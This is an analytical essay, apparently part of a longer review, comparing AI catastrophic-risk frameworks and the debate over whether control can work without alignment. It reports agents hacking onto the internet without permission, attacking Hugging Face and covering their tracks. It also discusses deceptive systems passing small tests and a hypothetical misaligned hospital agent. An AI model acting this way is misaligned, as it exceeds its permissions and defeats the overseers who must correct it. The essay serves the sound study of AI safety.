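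The same pressure applies to verifying that an AI is aligned. Even if a company has built a trustworthy system, proving this may be slow and expensive, and a competitor that settles for a system that seems fine can release it months earlier.

The two countries could sign a treaty that requires both to keep the checks. Good AI might help them find terms and detect cheating, but it would also help each side find ways around the treaty. People have often failed to end arms races that both sides could see were wasteful. Nobody has good evidence on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more capable at once.

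The objection is strong for a single country whose institutions still work, because that country could tax AI companies or give every citizen shares in them while most people still had jobs and influence. It is weaker for countries or companies in close competition. An AI with strict rules against helping to overthrow a government, which would guard against coups, might also refuse to help citizens organise against a government that had stopped listening to them, even if it agreed with their criticism.

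### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her alternative is the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions, each survivable, build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

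In the decisive case, a single system affects almost everything, and nothing opposes it strongly enough to stop it. In the accumulative case, many different systems cause local problems in the economy, politics or the armed forces, and these problems make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, small errors in AI systems spread into hospitals and communication networks, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

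Kasirzadeh's scenario is slow, like gradual disempowerment, and Chin puts the two in one category, but they are different dangers. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes criminals and systems that malfunction at the worst moment, so the harm doesn't come only from AI that does what people tell it. It also ends in collapse, whereas the country that lives on taxes from AI companies never collapses. That country's economy may grow every year while its people lose their influence.

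| Danger | What starts it | How it ends | Must an AI malfunction or disobey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | One superintelligent system with a harmful goal | A sudden catastrophe | Yes, if having a goal nobody wanted counts |
| Accumulative risk | Many separate harms, including misuse and errors | A shock, then collapse | No, but errors make it worse |
| AI-enabled coup | A person or small group | One group holds power | No |
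| Gradual disempowerment | Competition to replace people with AI | Society works but no longer depends on people | No |

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that trouble can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

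For decisive risks, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends many regulators, each watching its own sector and sharing what it finds, much as financial regulators look for danger to the whole banking system. Regulators watching for signs of collapse might still miss gradual disempowerment, because a country's income and the quality of its services could both be rising. They would also have to track measures such as how much of the government's revenue still comes from people's work.

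### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers. He argues that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. He thinks people would organise against AI long before they had lost everything. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

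He also expects AI's effects to differ between countries, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government tightly controls companies and public debate. And people may react to what they *expect* AI to do. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they believe very advanced AI is coming, whether or not it arrives.

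His criticism of Kasirzadeh goes a little too far. She allows for temporary recoveries, and in her account citizens do resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. But he is right that organised conflict gets little attention in either scenario, and the prediction that billions of people will quietly accept losing their livelihoods needs more support than it has received.

His historical examples show that people resist, but not that they win. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the British government used thousands of soldiers to suppress the Luddites. A government that could use obedient machines instead of soldiers would not have to worry about its forces sympathising with the crowd.

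A more encouraging example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who won limits on how studios may use AI. They had bargaining power because the studios still needed people to write scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions listen to people, such resistance will work best while AI cannot yet replace the people resisting.

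## The argument that capability is not the same as power

Hollywood writers could bargain because the studios still needed them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the world will keep needing people's work for decades, however capable AI becomes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the strongest academic case against treating capability as the danger. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world a great deal, but slowly enough for people to shape the result.

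Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and their argument allows for this. In a follow-up post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that people should not doubt their view because of a new breakthrough or adopt it because of a disappointing model. Their concern is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and a system needs more than capability to get it. The hospital's agent could rewrite the booking rules only because the managers had connected it to the booking system.

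According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping power away from very capable systems, and hope instead to give those systems the right goals. The two researchers recommend focusing on keeping power away from such systems rather than relying on their goals.

### From a new method to a changed society

They divide AI's progress from research to use in society into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay, and the World Bank has put the slides online.

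| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Expensive hardware, and researchers who crowd around fashionable ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Errors that tests miss, and knowledge that organisations never write down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Old habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Company structures, laws and social norms |

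Their main precedent is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early figures for generative AI also look less dramatic when measured by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

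Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but this has taken over two decades because letting them learn by crashing would endanger people.

Narayanan and Kapoor use one example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models. It is less reassuring than they intend, because the hospitals in it had adopted a model that didn't work. The software company Epic sold them a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

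### Control without the right goals

People can control AI more easily if it cannot outwit them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, to judge whether it can, AI should be compared with people who have AI's help. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, and people are more powerful now because of their knowledge and tools. In chess, a machine is so fast that a human partner adds almost nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

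Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent, found it implausible that humans are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, since evolution never selected our ancestors for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chance and the available data set the limit, not the forecaster's brain.

Their prediction will be hard to test. They say that better AI improves both sides of the comparison, and if the human team can use the latest model, that model can hardly beat the team by much. The prediction about persuasion is also hard to test, because an ethical experiment cannot ask people to give up very much. In one experiment they discuss, the most a participant could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

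Some ways of controlling a system work whatever its goals are. Suppose the hospital had used a few from Narayanan and Kapoor's list. The principle of "least privilege" gives each user only the access a task requires, so the agent that orders syringes could not have changed appointments. A circuit breaker would have stopped the agent if waiting times passed a set limit. Auditors would have reviewed its past decisions, a simpler and more reliable AI would have monitored it between audits, and staff could have reversed any change it made. The misaligned agent's goal would still have been to delay elderly patients' appointments, but these controls would have limited the delays, provided that somebody had thought to measure waiting times.

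"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more jobs will consist of overseeing AI, and that market forces will bring this about because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. The paper opposes having a person approve every action. That person would soon approve actions without checking them, or a hospital that required approvals would lose out to a competitor that had dropped them.

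This works as a defence against AI that fails. But the hospital whose agent did everything well had no commercial reason to keep its planners, and its board would have had no market signal that it was losing the ability to judge the agent's work.

### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor take the main catastrophic risks one at a time. They expect companies to prevent most accidents, because accidents are expensive, and want regulation to cover the rest. They admit that this could fail if one company's agent ran almost every consumer device, since the company would go bankrupt only after the harm was done. They propose preventing such concentration.

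*Arms races*, in which competitors cut safety to get ahead, have happened in American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. They ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of the harm. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to decide who won, though a handful of companies is weak evidence. They concede that social media went differently. Proving that a particular feed damaged a particular society is much harder than tracing a crash to a car, which investigators can usually do, so the companies paid little for any harm. Gradual disempowerment would be much closer to the social media case, because its harm would also be hard to trace.

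They see little reason for countries to race each other into accidents, because the country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the damage. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not set off an arms race. But their essay excludes military AI, which is a large omission. In Cybernews' *AI revolution fears grow as Oxford expert challenges hype*, Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford says that the United States was about to board a ship, risking a confrontation with China, before officials realised that AI had made up the intelligence behind the operation. If her account is right, this was a pure malfunction, and it could have started a conflict between two nuclear powers.

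On *misuse*, they argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A persuasive email might be marketing or phishing, which tricks people into giving away their passwords, and only the sender knows which. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training therefore protect people better than a model's refusals do. For biological weapons, they would focus on screening purchases of dangerous materials. They also warn that models trained to refuse harmful requests will refuse to help defenders, a problem Hugging Face ran into after the breach of July 2026.

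Their definition of *misalignment* closely fits the distinction between malfunction and capability. In an accident, a system fails to work as designed, whereas a misaligned system works as designed, but the design or the command was not what people meant. They doubt that misalignment will lead to catastrophe, because organisations test systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole some, it would be sent for repair the same day.

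A deceptive system might pass the small tests to get the large job. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that overseers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to help detect deception. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements soon removed the worry. But astronomers knew which measurements would settle the matter and had seven years to make them, while AI researchers have not agreed on any measurement that would show the risk from misalignment to be zero.

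### Resilience, and the fear of central control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if people cannot predict which harms will come, they should build resilience, meaning the ability to cope with harm in general. This includes protecting the free press, setting up early-warning systems, requiring companies to report incidents, shielding whistleblowers and helping defenders adopt AI. These measures make sense whether or not superintelligence is coming. But releasing models for anyone to download spreads power more widely if AI is a normal technology, and could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

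They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on downloadable models. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Nonproliferation would also leave much of the world's software dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one would expose everybody who used it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes the danger of catastrophic misuse more seriously than they do, but she too concludes, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that a strict regime would be ineffective and damage people's freedom.

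Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, considers concentrated control of AI the greater danger. In October 2023, he accused the heads of rival AI companies of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit them. Meta, where he was then chief AI scientist, was giving its own models away and stood to lose from such rules. He wrote on X that if the rivals succeeded, the real catastrophe would follow, because a few companies would control AI. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever owned the assistants would have enormous influence over what people believe.

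LeCun also fears AI that works, since no company could control what people believe with an assistant that nobody wanted to use. *AI-enabled coups* raises the same worry but proposes sharing the most capable systems among a few accountable institutions, whereas LeCun would let everyone have them. His remedy is harder to undo, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

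Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, inequality, surveillance, lost jobs and the decline of the press deserve far more attention than extinction. Other critics make the stronger claim that discussing extinction takes attention away from such harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued this in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

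Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. People in every group were already more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

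This is good evidence that one worry does not displace the other in readers' minds, at least after they read a few headlines. It doesn't settle the dispute, because critics are often thinking of research money and legislators' time, and it is harder for a legislature to act on both worries than for a person to hold both.

### Can people keep power away from a capable system?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published Alexander's full reply as *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Critics doubt that people can keep capability and power separate for long, though few deny that the two are different.

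People may hand over the power themselves. A company that makes its AI agents wait for permission is slower than one that does not, and under enough pressure it will grant them access before anybody has shown it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation can remove the incentive, as it did in meatpacking. This is convincing where there is a regulator and an obvious victim, but less so for two rival countries or for harm that shows up only after 20 years.

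A system might also take power that nobody gave it. Some capabilities, most plainly hacking, are skills at gaining access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked their way onto the internet without permission. Limits on a system's permissions are only as strong as the software that enforces them, and a sufficiently good hacker can find holes in that software. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to intervene at the step from capability to power, but for skills like hacking that step may be very short.

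Software research may also escape the usual delays. An AI company that uses its own model to do research does not have to persuade customers or rebuild a factory. Electricity needed decades to change industry, but AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in under a year and a half. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improving AI would still run into obstacles in the outside world, which no redesign of the AI can remove. Those obstacles should slow AI's spread through hospitals and courts, but they would do less to slow an improvement in hacking, because a hacker does not need a hospital's cooperation to attack it.

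### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a workshop with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Over two days the participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's authors then wrote a joint statement with Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

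Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the three *AI 2027* authors that AI is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would *not* be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Strong AGI means systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would have failed if such systems arrived that soon. They don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

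On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Both oppose letting current AI run critical systems by itself, and both hold that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid advances in secret. *AI 2027* therefore accepts the distinction between capability and power and supports acting on it now. It differs from Narayanan and Kapoor on what happens later, because it predicts that every control except alignment will fail as systems become far more capable than people.

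### The argument after the events of 2026

Several of the predictions from 2025 already look doubtful. Both sides of the joint statement expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK with only light guidance. In November, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, according to Mother Jones. A person was involved each time, but that leaves little room to argue that the AI wasn't working independently. Both sides also wrote that AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but OpenAI's agents kept their operation going for days.

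In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed their own record in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They had argued that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of development matters little. They now say they paid too little attention to what can go wrong during development and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They underestimated how unevenly AI improves, so they were surprised by how quickly it got better at hacking.

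They have also changed their view of control. In September 2025 their guide said that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem "particularly hard". A year later they wrote that control is "not a solved problem", though they are cautiously optimistic that it can keep up with capability if companies invest enough. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. The 2025 essay held that powerful AI often favours defenders in cybersecurity. They now think it is plausible that better agents will upset that balance, and they call for urgent action.

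They also claim to have been right in expecting dangerous behaviour to appear early and in small ways. They point out that the public learned of the misbehaving agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is a fair point about the incidents we know of, but an agent that covered its tracks well would not be among them. Even though these agents covered theirs badly, OpenAI recognised its own part in the attack only a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

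The claim that society changes slowly has held up best, at least outside the AI companies. OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the research tasks that take a person a few hours, which is the gap between capability and reliability that the essay describes. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", listed on their newsletter's *At a glance* page. In Yascha Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expects the economic changes to take decades. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeats that institutions will change more slowly than AI, and announces a research organisation that will study how fast AI spreads and whether it can improve itself.

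Nobody has yet tested the most important premise, that people can keep control of a system much more capable than they are without relying on its goals. The July agents were good at hacking but bad at hiding, and most of them ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. It is also not yet known whether public anger will make companies more careful, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the answer will test their own framework.
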